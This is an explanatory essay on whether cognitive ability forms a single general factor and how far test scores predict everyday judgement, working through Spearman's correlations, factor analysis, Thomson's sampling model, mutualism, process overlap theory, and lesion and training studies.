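# Intelligence and everyday judgement: is cognitive ability a single dimension?

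## What do mental tests have in common?

Cognitive ability is the capacity to learn, remember, reason and solve problems. Psychologists measure it with tests of skills such as vocabulary, arithmetic, memory for digits, pattern completion and spatial imagination. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported in *General Intelligence* that schoolboys who ranked high on one measure tended to rank high on the others. Later researchers found the same with larger samples and many more tests. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across people, a pattern called the positive manifold. Psychologists summarise what a set of these tests share in one statistical variable, the general factor or *g*, and an IQ score estimates where a person stands on it.

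Specialists who are superb at work but foolish outside it are familiar, such as the mathematician who puts a pension into an obvious fraud or the surgeon who cannot see that a business partner is lying. Yet many people reason that if ability at one mental task goes with ability at others, someone brilliant at a hard technical task should also be good at everyday judgement. Everyday judgement means deciding what to believe or do in ordinary matters, such as money, health, people and plans, where information is incomplete and nobody has set the problem.

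By 1904, critics of British public examinations had long complained that a man could excel at Greek syntax and be useless in command of troops. Spearman thought this complaint was of little use without measurement. He proposed to find out how well each examination measures general intelligence, and then how much general intelligence matters for a given post compared with qualities such as honesty, zeal and force of will.

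### Correlation, cause and guarantee

People who draw conclusions about everyday judgement from test scores usually combine three claims. The first is that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. The second is that one underlying ability causes this correlation. The third is that high ability in one domain guarantees competence in another. People who accept the first claim often think it proves the other two.

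Positive correlations between mental tests do not prove that the tests share a single cause. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer gives a short argument for this in Cato Unbound's *The Fundamental Intuition*. If every mental test draws on some mixture of two unrelated abilities, h and i, all the tests will still correlate positively, because lacking either ability never raises a score. For example, suppose tests A and B each have a loading of 0.8 on h and 0.2 on i, where a loading is the correlation between a test and a factor, and let tests C and D have the reverse. The lecture notes *Factor Analysis* (2010) derive the rule for calculating the correlation between two tests in such cases, which is to multiply their loadings on each factor and add the products. A and B then correlate 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, while A and C correlate 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Every correlation is positive, even though the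 example includes no general ability.

Even if mental abilities shared a single cause, being good at one would not guarantee being good at another, because a correlation is a tendency that allows exceptions. The best musician in one of Spearman's schools was far from the top intellectually, although musical talent and school marks correlated strongly there. Spearman wrote that a correlation, far from ruling out exceptions, "proclaims them and even estimates their exact probability". A foolish surgeon is therefore compatible with a correlation between abilities. When two abilities correlate 0.5 and both follow the normal bell curve, one in three people who are above average on one are below average on the other.

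The remaining question is how strongly test scores correlate with everyday judgement, and answering it requires some way to measure that judgement.

### How researchers measure everyday judgement

Everyday judgement is hard to test because, by definition, it has no examiner. One approach is to use reasoning problems that have a correct answer under logic or probability theory. A typical problem gives the frequency of a disease and the accuracy of a test for it, then asks how likely a person who tests positive is to be ill. These problems are easy to score, but they partly resemble an IQ test because an examiner sets the question and supplies the facts.

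Situational judgement tests are closer to everyday life. They describe a predicament, such as a colleague taking credit for shared work, and ask which of several responses is best. The answer key comes from a panel of experts or from majority opinion, and a respondent may know the approved answer without acting on it. Wisdom researchers instead ask people to talk through a dilemma, and raters score what they say for things like attention to other people's interests and awareness of what the speaker does not know. Other studies use no tests and instead count life outcomes such as debts, accidents, illness and lost jobs. These outcomes reflect decisions with real stakes, but they also depend a good deal on luck and family money.

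Spearman also used reputation as a measure. At a village school in Berkshire he took the twenty-four oldest children, called the eldest to his house and asked her to rank her schoolmates for "sharpness and common sense out of school". The second eldest came in as she left and, with no warning of what he wanted, gave her own ranking. The two lists correlated at 0.64. Ratings for common sense and for cleverness at school correlated at 0.55 on average. After allowing for the raters' errors, Spearman put the correlation between common sense and general intelligence at 0.98.

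The raw correlation of 0.55 is more believable than the corrected 0.98, which would mean that common sense is simply general intelligence. Even the raw figure is a correlation between two reputations. The sample was two dozen children, and the judges were two of their classmates, who may well have assumed that children who did well in lessons also had good sense outside them. Spearman worried that his raters shared a prejudice, but decided it was negligible because two ways of correcting for error gave similar answers. That check is weak against a prejudice that everyone in the village held.

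### Reading a correlation

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely people's standing on one measure follows their standing on another. Among the boys in Spearman's other main school, French and mathematics correlated 0.67. So for a boy whose French was one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) above average, the best guess for his mathematics was 0.67 of a standard deviation above average. Squaring the coefficient gives the variance explained, so French accounted for 45 per cent of the differences between the boys in mathematics.

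Two things commonly make an observed correlation smaller than the real relation between the abilities. One is measurement error. The reliability of a test is its correlation with an equivalent version of itself, and for two examination papers in the same subject Spearman found it to be 0.86 on average. A test that does not agree perfectly with itself cannot agree perfectly with anything else. Spearman's remedy, still in use, is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

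latent correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

The latent correlation estimates how strongly two traits would correlate if they were measured without error. Spearman's Latin and French measures correlated at 0.59. The two Latin measures correlated with each other at 0.66 and the two French measures at 0.71, so the estimated latent correlation is 0.59 ÷ √(0.66 × 0.71) = 0.86.

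Spearman tested his correction for measurement error with a shooting exercise. A man and a woman each fired twice at a target of numbered bands, aiming at the same series of numbers every time. The numbers they hit correlated only 0.52 between the two people. The man's two rounds correlated 0.74 with each other and the woman's 0.36. Using these figures, the formula raised 0.52 to 1.00, which was correct because both had aimed at the same series. But the correction also magnifies any errors in the numbers that go into it. When Spearman applied it to the link between sensory discrimination and intelligence, some of his estimates came out at 1.01 and 1.04, above the maximum possible correlation of 1. He averaged them with lower estimates from another formula and concluded that the correspondence was complete.

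The other distortion is range restriction, which weakens a correlation when researchers study only part of the population. If two abilities correlate 0.50 in the whole population, the correlation falls to about 0.28 in a group selected on one of them so that its spread on that ability is half as wide. Spearman suspected a similar effect when researchers at Columbia University found almost no relation between laboratory tests and students' marks, since students are already selected from the most able. The psychologist J. P. Guilford later reported that up to a quarter of the correlations between diverse tests in his research were indistinguishable from zero, but his subjects were mostly university students. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog essay that defends *g*, describes a 1988 reanalysis by Alliger in which all those correlations became positive after correction for range restriction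 and similar distortions.

This is relevant to the foolish specialist, because someone who works among physicists sees only a narrow range of human ability. Within that range, intelligence and good sense may look unrelated even if they go together in the general population. The observation is still a fair guide when choosing between two physicists, but a poor guide to whether physicists have better judgement than other people.

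### Spearman's single factor

Spearman's best-known figures come from a preparatory school that trained boys mainly for Harrow. He had the boys' examination ranks in four subjects, which he adjusted for age. One subject, "English", covered all lessons taught in English, such as history and geography. He also had a ranking of the boys' musical ability, and he tested their pitch discrimination himself with a one-stringed instrument.

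| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch discrimination | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All the correlations are positive, but Spearman was more struck by their order. Classics correlates most highly with everything else, French comes next, and the correlations shrink steadily towards the bottom right of the table. He explained this pattern with what became the two-factor model, in which each measure reflects a general factor shared by all of them and a specific factor unique to it. Measures differ only in how much of each factor they contain.

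Under this model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on *g*. This implies a condition on any four tests, called the tetrad equation. If the tests are split into two pairs and the correlations of the two pairs are multiplied, the product must be the same however the tests are paired. For the four school subjects, the three possible products are close, at 0.83 × 0.64 = 0.53, 0.78 × 0.67 = 0.52 and 0.70 × 0.67 = 0.47. The invented tests that drew on two unrelated abilities fail badly, with 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.46 against 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.10. The equation can therefore distinguish some data that need two factors from data that need only one, which is impossible from the fact that the correlations are positive alone.

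Spearman concluded that all intellectual activity draws on one common function, but his evidence was thin for such a broad claim. His main series rested on 22 boys, and a correlation of 0.51 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The logic also has a gap, because other models imply the same tetrad equations, as *Factor Analysis* points out. Data that satisfy the equations therefore do not prove that a general factor exists.

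### A factor analysis by hand

Researchers use factor analysis, the family of methods that grew out of Spearman's paper, to look for a smaller number of unobserved variables that would produce a given table of correlations. In a simple example, four tests each have scores scaled to a variance of 1, and every pair of tests correlates 0.5.

A related shortcut, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most across people, given that the squared weights add up to 1. The tests are interchangeable here, so the weights must be equal, which makes each one ½. The four tests' own variances contribute 4 × ¼ × 1 = 1 to the variance of the sum, and the correlations between the twelve ordered pairs of tests contribute 12 × ¼ × 0.5 = 1.5. The total, 2.5, is the eigenvalue of the first principal component. Since the four tests have a total variance of 4, this component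 accounts for 2.5 ÷ 4, or 62.5 per cent of the total variance.

If we fit Spearman's model instead, all four loadings must be equal and the product of any two must be 0.5, so each loading is √0.5, or 0.71. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, so the factor explains 50 per cent of the variance in each test and in the battery as a whole.

The same data give 62.5 per cent for the principal component and 50 per cent for the factor model. The figures differ because a principal component is a sum of actual scores, which reflect everything peculiar to each test, including its measurement error. Of the component's variance of 2.5, the shared factor contributes 2.0 and the peculiarities of the four tests contribute 0.5. The factor model excludes that 0.5, so its figure is 2.0 ÷ 4, or 50 per cent.

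Component analysis and factor analysis use different values on the diagonal of the correlation table, where each test is paired with itself. Component analysis uses 1. Factor analysis uses the share of the test's variance that the common factors explain, which is 0.5 in the example. The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone (1934) named this share the communality in *The Vectors of Mind*. Reliability, which is easily confused with communality, also includes whatever a test measures consistently but shares with no other test. If one of the four tests had a reliability of 0.86, its variance would divide into 0.50 shared with the others, 0.36 specific to that test and 0.14 error.

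The difference between the two methods matters most in small batteries. With four uncorrelated tests, the first component would still explain 25 per cent of the variance, while a factor model would explain none. With 42 tests that all correlate 0.5, the component's share is 51 per cent and the two methods nearly agree. A published claim that *g* explains some percentage of test performance therefore means little unless the reader knows which method produced the figure and what it is a percentage of.

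### Thurstone and the separate abilities

The four-test example fits one factor because its numbers were chosen to fit. Real batteries did not fit one factor once they grew larger and more varied. *Factor Analysis* records that departures from the tetrad equations were too large to attribute to chance. Thurstone wrote that the criterion was "rarely satisfied in practice", and that where it did hold, the investigators had picked tests with only one thing in common or discarded the tests that did not fit.

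The misfit can arise when two tests both depend on fast writing, a large vocabulary or skill with geometrical figures, because they then correlate more than their loadings on *g* predict. Spearman's data on Latin and French marks were an early case. Even after correction, marks in the two languages shared only 74 per cent of their variance, and he accepted that each pair of measures contained something of its own.

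Thurstone thought the failure showed only that a battery needs more than one common factor, and that both defenders of *g*, who blamed the tests, and opponents, who rejected *g*, had misread it. He rewrote the method to find the smallest number of factors that would reproduce the whole table of correlations in each set of data. He agreed with Spearman about the positive manifold, writing in effect that tasks that call for cleverness will all correlate positively, however varied they are. One factor can therefore always stand out from the rest. But he objected that this prominent factor changes with the battery. A new battery made from a few tests in each of several batteries that satisfy Spearman's criterion can fail it. The statistics then give no basis for choosing which battery's common factor to call *g*.

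In 1938 Thurstone published a test of seven primary abilities: verbal comprehension, word fluency, facility with numbers, spatial visualisation, associative memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. He presented them as independent. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* recounts that Spearman and Hans Eysenck each reanalysed his data within a year, found that the abilities correlated with one another and argued that a general factor fitted them. Thurstone later accepted the idea of a hierarchy with *g* at the top.

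Holzinger and Harman (1938) had meanwhile analysed Thurstone's battery of fifty-seven tests by a bi-factor method, which fits one general factor alongside several group factors, each limited to a cluster of tests. Their group factors agreed very closely with his. The two analyses conflicted less than they appeared to, because both the clusters and the overlap between them were in the data. Thurstone himself had compared the choice of factors to describing the motion of a particle, which a physicist may draw as a single arrow or break into components along x, y and z without asking which of these the particle "really" has.

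### The hierarchy of broad abilities

Most psychologists now describe test performance with a hierarchy of abilities. The standard version comes from the American psychologist John Carroll, whose book *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) set out three levels, or strata. The bottom level contains narrow skills such as memory span. The middle level contains broad abilities such as reasoning with new material, acquired knowledge and spatial processing, each covering a group of related skills. The top level is the general factor.

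Raymond Cattell, a student of Spearman's, and Cattell's own student John Horn had arrived at a similar list of broad abilities from a different starting point. They began by distinguishing fluid ability, which is used to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, which consists of what a person has learned. The combined scheme is called Cattell–Horn–Carroll, or CHC, and most major individual intelligence tests now follow it. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, reports that the test author Richard Woodcock brokered the joint label in 1999 for practical reasons, and likens the result to an arranged marriage. Horn and Carroll never agreed about *g*. Horn held that it was a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain. Carroll thought it might well reflect something biological, yet he too wrote that it could be "merely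 a mathematical artifact". Researchers have proposed several rival explanations of *g* and disagree about whether a single ability underlies it, but the hierarchy does not depend on the answer.

The middle level is less settled than the diagrams in test manuals suggest. Major, Johnson and Deary (2012), in *Comparing Models of Intelligence in Project TALENT*, fitted three models to data from a nationally representative study of American high-school students in 1960. A model with verbal, perceptual and image-rotation abilities fitted better than CHC. *Exploratory and hierarchical factor analysis of the WJ-IV Cognitive at school age* reanalysed the norming data of a leading CHC-based battery and found four broad factors in each of two age groups, which differs from the number the publisher proposes.

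Critics have also complained that the evidence is circular, because the makers of the Woodcock–Johnson tests designed the batteries around the theory and then offered the results as support for it. McGrew, who worked with those teams, concedes that the criticism had merit in the early years. He answers it with a later analysis of six batteries and more than 3,900 people, which supported the CHC classification of 65 of 66 tests. That is good evidence that the tests cluster roughly as CHC proposes, but it does not rule out other groupings that fit equally well.

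Broad abilities can also be less closely related than the word "general" suggests. In a paper by Wendy Johnson and Thomas Bouchard, quoted in kitchen table math's *help desk* (2007), the verbal and perceptual factors correlated 0.80 and the perceptual and image-rotation factors 0.85, but the verbal and image-rotation factors correlated only 0.41. These are latent correlations, so they are already corrected for measurement error. A correlation of 0.41 means that verbal ability accounts for 17 per cent of the variance in people's ability to rotate images mentally.

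Carroll's scheme includes no broad ability for everyday judgement. The nearest candidate is an emotional intelligence factor that researchers have recently proposed adding to CHC.

### What large batteries show

The statistician Cosma Shalizi has argued that test makers create the positive manifold, because a test that failed to correlate with established IQ tests would never be accepted as an intelligence test. The best reply to this objection is to look at test batteries whose makers had no wish to find a general factor, or no way to arrange one.

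The designers of the 1989 Woodcock–Johnson test battery aimed to measure nine broad abilities and regarded *g* as a statistical artefact. Yet all the correlations among its 29 subtests are positive, ranging from 0.05 to 0.73, according to *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, which reports a reanalysis that Carroll published in 2003. The highest correlation is between tests of mathematical concepts and applied mathematical problems. The lowest is between repeating lists of words and recognising partly obscured pictures, where one score barely helps predict the other.

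The Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart provides a different kind of check because its tests came from three separate batteries. Johnson and Bouchard (2011), in *The MISTRA data*, describe 139 pairs of twins who grew up apart from early childhood and met again only as adults. Between 1979 and 2000, the twins and members of their families took 42 tests. All 861 correlations between pairs of tests are positive. The developers of one battery would have had little control over how its tests correlated with those in the other two.

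Tasks from outside the testing tradition also share a common factor. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget devised his tasks to chart how all children develop and took little interest in differences between them. When Humphreys and colleagues gave 27 of these tasks to 150 children in 1985, every task loaded on a common factor, with loadings from 0.32 to 0.80. Some of that strength comes from the sampling, because the researchers deliberately included extra children with mild intellectual disability. This widens the range of ability and inflates correlations, the opposite of what range restriction does.

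These results rebut the charge that psychometricians create the positive correlations between tests by discarding tests that do not fit. They do not fully rule out a subtler selection effect, because researchers still decide which tasks count as cognitive, and nearly all the tasks in these batteries are short, come with instructions and have a right answer.

Carroll fitted the Woodcock–Johnson data with a general factor, *g*, and nine narrower ones. The general factor accounted for 59 per cent of the common variance and the other nine for 41 per cent. Common variance excludes error and whatever is specific to a single test, so *g*'s share of the total variance is smaller. That share also varies widely between tests. Applied mathematical problems had the highest loading on *g*, 0.78, so *g* accounts for 61 per cent of the differences between people on that test. Recognising obscured pictures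 had the lowest, 0.28, or about 8 per cent. Textbooks usually put *g*'s share of the total variance across a battery at 40 to 50 per cent. No other single variable accounts for nearly as much, but half or more of the differences in test performance are due to narrower abilities, specific skills and error.

There is no comparable figure for everyday judgement, since these batteries barely sample it. The closest measure in common use is probably the Comprehension subtest of the Wechsler adult scale, which asks what one should do in ordinary predicaments and why societies have certain rules. In a sample of Scottish adults, it loaded 0.75 on *g*, as high as many of the academic subtests. But the examiner poses the question and the respondent only has to talk, so the subtest doesn't show whether someone who can explain why one should read a contract before signing it would actually read it.

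## Does a general factor mean one underlying ability?

Psychologists who accept that scores on all mental tests correlate positively still disagree about why. Some think a single property of the brain raises or lowers performance on every test. Others think tests draw on overlapping sets of small, separate processes. A third view is that separate abilities help one another grow during childhood, and a fourth is that a few control processes, such as attention, limit performance on almost any hard task. How much a high test score implies about everyday judgement depends on what produces the correlations.

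Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate the disagreement with thermometers and economic indices. If someone reads several poor thermometers in many places, the readings correlate because temperature drives them all, and factor analysis recovers the temperature. An economic index also summarises a set of correlated figures, but it does not cause them. Factor analysis would yield a general factor in both cases, so finding one does not show whether *g* resembles the temperature or the index.

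### A common cause

The American psychologist Arthur Jensen gave the fullest defence of the view that *g* is a biological property that affects performance on every cognitive test, usually through the broad abilities. The hypothesis is simple, since a single variable would account for hundreds of positive correlations between tests.

Its main weakness is that nobody has established what the property is. Spearman suggested a kind of mental energy. Later candidates include brain size, working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds) and how fast the brain processes information. Van der Maas and colleagues complain that Jensen's description in his book on the subject goes little further than "a biologically based variable". The loadings don't identify the property either. *More than just 1 g* describes the puzzle that the single tests with the highest loadings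 on *g* tend to measure acquired knowledge, while the broad ability closest to *g* is reasoning with new material. Still, not knowing the mechanism does not refute the hypothesis, since geneticists worked successfully with genes for decades before anyone knew what a gene was made of.

A common cause also need not be an ability. Cosma Shalizi illustrates this in the essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). Suppose that verbal, spatial and problem-solving ability sit in separate parts of the brain, depend on separate genes and do not improve one another. Poor nutrition, illness and stress would still harm all three, and children who were taught verbal skills well would tend to be taught problem-solving well too. The three abilities would therefore correlate, and the factor at the top of the hierarchy would measure the quality of a child's upbringing.

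### Thomson's independent elements

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1914 that the correlations do not require a common cause at all. Suppose the mind contains a large number *N* of independent elements, and a person's score on a test is the sum of their values on the elements that the test uses. Test A draws a fraction *p* of the elements at random and test B draws a fraction *q*. On average they then share *pqN* elements. If each element has a variance of 1, the two scores have variances of *pN* and *qN*, and their covariance comes entirely from the shared elements:

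correlation = pqN ÷ √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

Two tests that each use half of the elements correlate 0.5. Four such tests therefore produce exactly the four-test table that Spearman's model also fits. With 1,000 elements, each test uses 500 and any two tests share about 250, but only about 62 elements are used in all four.

In Thomson's model, two tests that use proportions p and q of the pool of elements have a correlation of √(pq), which is √p multiplied by √q. Every correlation is therefore the product of one number for each test, as in Spearman's model. The tetrad equations hold, and a factor analysis produces a general factor on which each test's loading is the square root of the proportion it uses. A high loading in Thomson's model means only that a test uses many elements. The applied mathematical problems in the Woodcock–Johnson battery, with a loading of 0.78, would use 61 per cent of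 the pool, and recognising obscured pictures, with a loading of 0.28, would use 8 per cent.

Psychologists paid the model little attention at first, partly because they found it hard to understand (Holden and Tanenbaum, 2023, *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*). Jensen and Hans Eysenck later raised objections, which van der Maas and colleagues summarise. They argued that some very narrow tests have high loadings, although a narrow test should use few elements. They also argued that some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, and that brain damage sometimes destroys one skill and spares the rest. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust. The objections also depend on guessing how many elements a test uses from its appearance, and nobody has a way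 to count them.

### Shalizi's simulations and the replies to them

Shalizi's essay revived Thomson's argument with computer simulations. In one, Shalizi generated a thousand tables of random positive correlations between five imaginary tests. A single factor described 47 per cent of the variance on average, even though no underlying ability had produced the correlations. With six tests the average was 43 per cent. When Shalizi allowed no correlation above 0.5, it fell to 29 per cent.

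The last figure is probably the fairest comparison with real batteries. *Overemphasized "g"* (Stankov, 2017) cites an average correlation of 0.29 between tests in Carroll's data, near the middle of that narrower range. The random tables also look one-dimensional only by the measure of variance described. In Shalizi's first table, the loadings imply a correlation of 0.52 between the first and fifth tests, but the actual correlation is 0.24. So the simulation shows that a large first factor is weak evidence for a common cause, but it does not reproduce the orderly pattern that impressed Spearman.

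A simulation of Thomson's model does produce a general factor. Shalizi invented eleven tests, the number in one version of the Wechsler adult scale, that drew on 2,766 independent abilities. Only three of these abilities entered every test. A single factor described 48 per cent of the variance in the scores of 1,000 simulated people, and a standard statistical check showed no sign that more than one factor was needed. Across a thousand new versions of the simulation, a single factor described 29 per cent of the variance on average.

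Shalizi concedes that this fit is too good, because real batteries such as the Wechsler fail the same check. Thomson's elements need some clustering, so that two verbal tests share more of them than a verbal test and a spatial test do. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn extended the model in 2009 to allow several factors.

*Is Psychometric g a Myth?* answers Shalizi partly by citing test batteries whose makers rejected *g*. The designers of one, the Cognitive Assessment System, built it to measure four processes: planning, attention, simultaneous processing and successive processing. When Keith and colleagues analysed it together with a later Woodcock–Johnson battery in 2001, the two batteries' general factors were statistically indistinguishable. Robert Sternberg's tests of analytic, creative and practical ability also turned out to correlate. These cases count heavily against Shalizi's suggestion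 that tests correlate because test makers design them to, but not against Thomson's model, in which any two tests that draw on the same pool will correlate, whatever their makers intended.

A more interesting reply is that different test batteries yield much the same *g*. Johnson and colleagues reported in 2004 that the general factors from the three batteries in the Minnesota twin study were completely correlated, and *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the finding with five batteries given to another group. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* treats this as evidence against Thomson's model, arguing that if the model were right, batteries with different tests should have different general factors. Shalizi had likewise written that the common factors of different batteries would agree only "by sheer luck".

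Jensen's view and Thomson's model both predict near-identical general factors. Under Thomson's formula, if every test in two batteries draws on half of one pool, any two tests correlate 0.5, whether they come from the same battery or different ones. The estimated latent correlation between the two general factors is then 0.5 ÷ √(0.5 × 0.5), or 1. Total scores would agree a little less well, correlating 0.91 for two batteries of ten such tests. Real full-scale IQ scores from different batteries typically correlate about 0.8, and some of that gap is measurement error. The finding that general factors are nearly identical does rule out the possibility that each battery taps a separate pool and has its own *g*.

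Defenders of *g* also point out that it is heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for part of the variation between people. Shalizi replies that a sum of heritable things is heritable even when the sum is meaningless. Height has a heritability of about 0.8 and the level of triglycerides (a fat) in the blood about 0.5, so a score that added the two would have a heritability somewhere in between. If each of Thomson's elements had a heritability of 0.5, the heritability of the general factor would be only slightly lower. Evidence that the same genes affect different tests would not settle the question either, because tests that share elements are also affected by the genes that influence those elements.

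Tests of learned material, such as vocabulary and arithmetic, tend to have both the highest heritabilities and the highest loadings on *g*. This fits poorly with the idea that *g* is a basic biological capacity. It makes more sense if genes act partly through years of learning, in which small initial advantages accumulate.

### Abilities that help one another grow

That kind of accumulation is central to mutualism, which van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed as an explanation of the positive manifold. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more complicated arguments, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of new words. The proposal borrows an equation that ecologists use for species that benefit one another:

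dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of one ability, such as vocabulary, and the left-hand side is its growth rate. The constant aᵢ sets how fast the ability can grow, and Kᵢ is the ceiling it would reach without the other abilities. With the first term alone, growth speeds up while xᵢ is small and slows to zero as xᵢ approaches Kᵢ, which gives an S-shaped curve. The second term adds the boost from every other ability j. Mᵢⱼ is the strength of that boost, and the product xᵢxⱼ makes it larger when both abilities are well developed. The ceiling is a weighted average of a genetic and an environmental contribution. In the model's main demonstration the ceilings are uncorrelated, so a person with a high ceiling for vocabulary is no more likely than anyone else to have a high ceiling for reasoning.

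Growth stops when the two terms cancel, and the equation then simplifies to:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each ability ends at its own ceiling plus a fraction of every other ability's final level. If reasoning and vocabulary both have ceilings of 10 and help each other with a strength of 0.2, both end at 12.5. In a person whose reasoning ceiling is 12, reasoning ends at 14.6 and vocabulary at 12.9, even though the vocabulary ceiling is still 10. Across many people, this spillover creates positive correlations between abilities. With four abilities whose ceilings vary equally, a mutual strength of only 0.16 gives a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, as in the four-test table. Van der Maas and colleagues state that, in general, a mutualism model with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same covariances.

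Not every ability has to help every other, and some can hinder others, as long as most interactions are positive. The help can also pass through other people. In an example from the economist William Dickens, a child who is slightly better at basketball gets better training and so becomes much better. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objects that *g* is stable from about the age of three, whereas correlations that build up over childhood should start weak. Van der Maas and Kan reply that his main premise is wrong.

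### Shared control processes

Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory keeps Thomson's overlapping elements but holds that some are used far more widely than others. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that a test draws on several executive processes, which control attention, and on processes specific to its own domain, such as handling words or shapes. Most tests correlate because most need the executive processes. The general factor is a composite of the broad abilities, not a single ability. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (McGrew, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) similarly compares the general factor to a car's horsepower, which results from the fuel, ignition, cooling and other systems working together and is not a part of the engine.

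Executive processes act as a bottleneck, because strength in one domain cannot make up for a failure of attention. Suppose a person has a 60 per cent chance of getting the executive part of a spatial problem right and a 95 per cent chance of getting the spatial part right. If a correct answer requires both, the chance of one is 57 per cent, and perfect spatial skill would raise it only to 60 per cent. The same executive weakness would also limit the person's performance on verbal problems.

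The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, people did worse on a difficult test of pattern reasoning when an extra load was placed on the control component of working memory. Loads on the components that only store sounds or images did not have this effect, as Kovacs and Conway would expect. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021) looked for the executive processes directly, using tasks that required people to suppress a response, switch between rules or clear something from memory. The factors moderately related to reasoning reflected general processing speed. This result is less helpful to the theory because speed is one candidate for a single common cause.

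The four accounts can also all be partly true. Van der Maas and colleagues combine them in one model, in which abilities help one another grow, working memory influences more abilities than most others do, and each test samples several abilities. In such a model, a measure of working memory could correlate almost perfectly with *g* even though working memory is not the only source of *g*.

### Evidence from brain damage

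If *g* depends on one property of the brain, some kinds of damage should lower scores on every test. If tests instead draw on thousands of scattered elements, a small injury should lower all scores a little or a few scores a lot, depending on how the elements are arranged.

In *Cognition disconnected*, Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026) examined 473 patients with localized brain damage, using 23 cognitive tests. They separated a general factor, *g*, from factors for language, memory, processing speed and visuospatial ability, and identified the injuries associated with low scores on each. Low *g* was associated mainly with damage in the left hemisphere, especially around the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes and in the white matter that connects distant regions. After they removed *g* from the separate abilities, the maps of damage for those abilities overlapped significantly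 less.

Two of the patients show why it is useful to separate *g* from specific abilities. Both had poor visuospatial scores. One, with an injury in the right hemisphere, had average *g* and a specific visuospatial deficit. The other, with an injury in the left hemisphere, had low *g*, and the visuospatial deficit disappeared once *g* was taken into account.

These results count against a version of Thomson's model in which all elements are equally important and spread evenly through the brain. They do not favour a common cause over process overlap theory, because damage to a network that controls attention would also lower many different scores. Damage to white matter could have the same effect by cutting connections between many separate processes. Sozer and colleagues assumed a general factor in their statistical model and did not set out to test where it comes from. They also leave open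 why *g* depends more on the left hemisphere, where language is usually based, although their battery had about as many visual tests as verbal ones.

### Following children over time

Mutualism, unlike the other accounts, predicts that a high level of one ability should be followed by faster improvement in another. Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested this in 2017 by giving people in late adolescence and early adulthood tests of vocabulary and pattern reasoning twice. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports effects in both directions. Initial vocabulary accounted for 4.1 per cent of the differences in how much people's reasoning improved, and initial reasoning for 2.1 per cent of the differences in vocabulary growth. The mutualism model also fitted better than its competitors. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary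 and Reasoning in Young Children*, Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight, who were tested three times. Their simulations also showed that data of this kind could have favoured the rival models.

These effects are small, which the model allows, but the evidence is observational. A good school or an educated family could produce both a large vocabulary now and faster growth in reasoning later, without either ability helping the other.

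*Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) examines whether abilities that correlate across children also change together within a child. Its best evidence comes from 313 children in Cyprus, aged about six to eleven at the start, who were tested once a year for three years on attention, working memory and two kinds of reasoning. A general factor appeared every year, and children largely kept their rank on it, with a correlation of 0.71 between the first and third years. But children who improved more than expected in one of the four areas did not tend to do so in the others. The average correlation between improvements in different areas was 0.03 over the first year and −0.04 over the second. The children who improved most in the first year were also not the ones who improved most in the second.

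This is hard to reconcile with a single mental capacity that grows faster in some children than in others, since its growth should improve all four areas together. A common cause that is largely fixed by the age of six would still be consistent with the finding. The results do not support mutualism either. Of 24 possible effects of one area on later performance in another, none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. These results call for caution because a measure of change contains the errors of two measurements, which hides real correlations. The study also did not measure vocabulary, one of the two abilities in Kievit's work. In another of the paper's samples, of 268 children tested twice, a single dimension did account for 41 per cent of the differences in one-year change. Improvement seems to be general in some periods and not in others, which no simple version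 of any of the four accounts predicts.

### Training one ability

Training offers a cleaner test in principle, because the researcher chooses which ability to improve. If the common cause is biological, practice on one kind of test should not change it, so other scores should stay the same. Under process overlap theory, better control of attention should raise scores on almost all tests. Under mutualism, some benefit should spread to other abilities, but slowly and weakly. In the example with four abilities, a lasting rise in the ceiling of one would eventually raise each of the others by about a quarter as much. Training that raised an ability temporarily without raising its ceiling would have no lasting effect, even on that ability.

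Attempts to raise *g* have largely failed, according to McGrew and colleagues. In another study in the 2026 paper, Demetriou and colleagues gave 155 children aged five to seven 30 sessions of practice on attention tasks, about two weeks apart. They tested the children's memory, reasoning, language and mathematics at the beginning, middle and end. Across 64 analyses, they found no effect of the practice on these untrained abilities that remained significant after correction.

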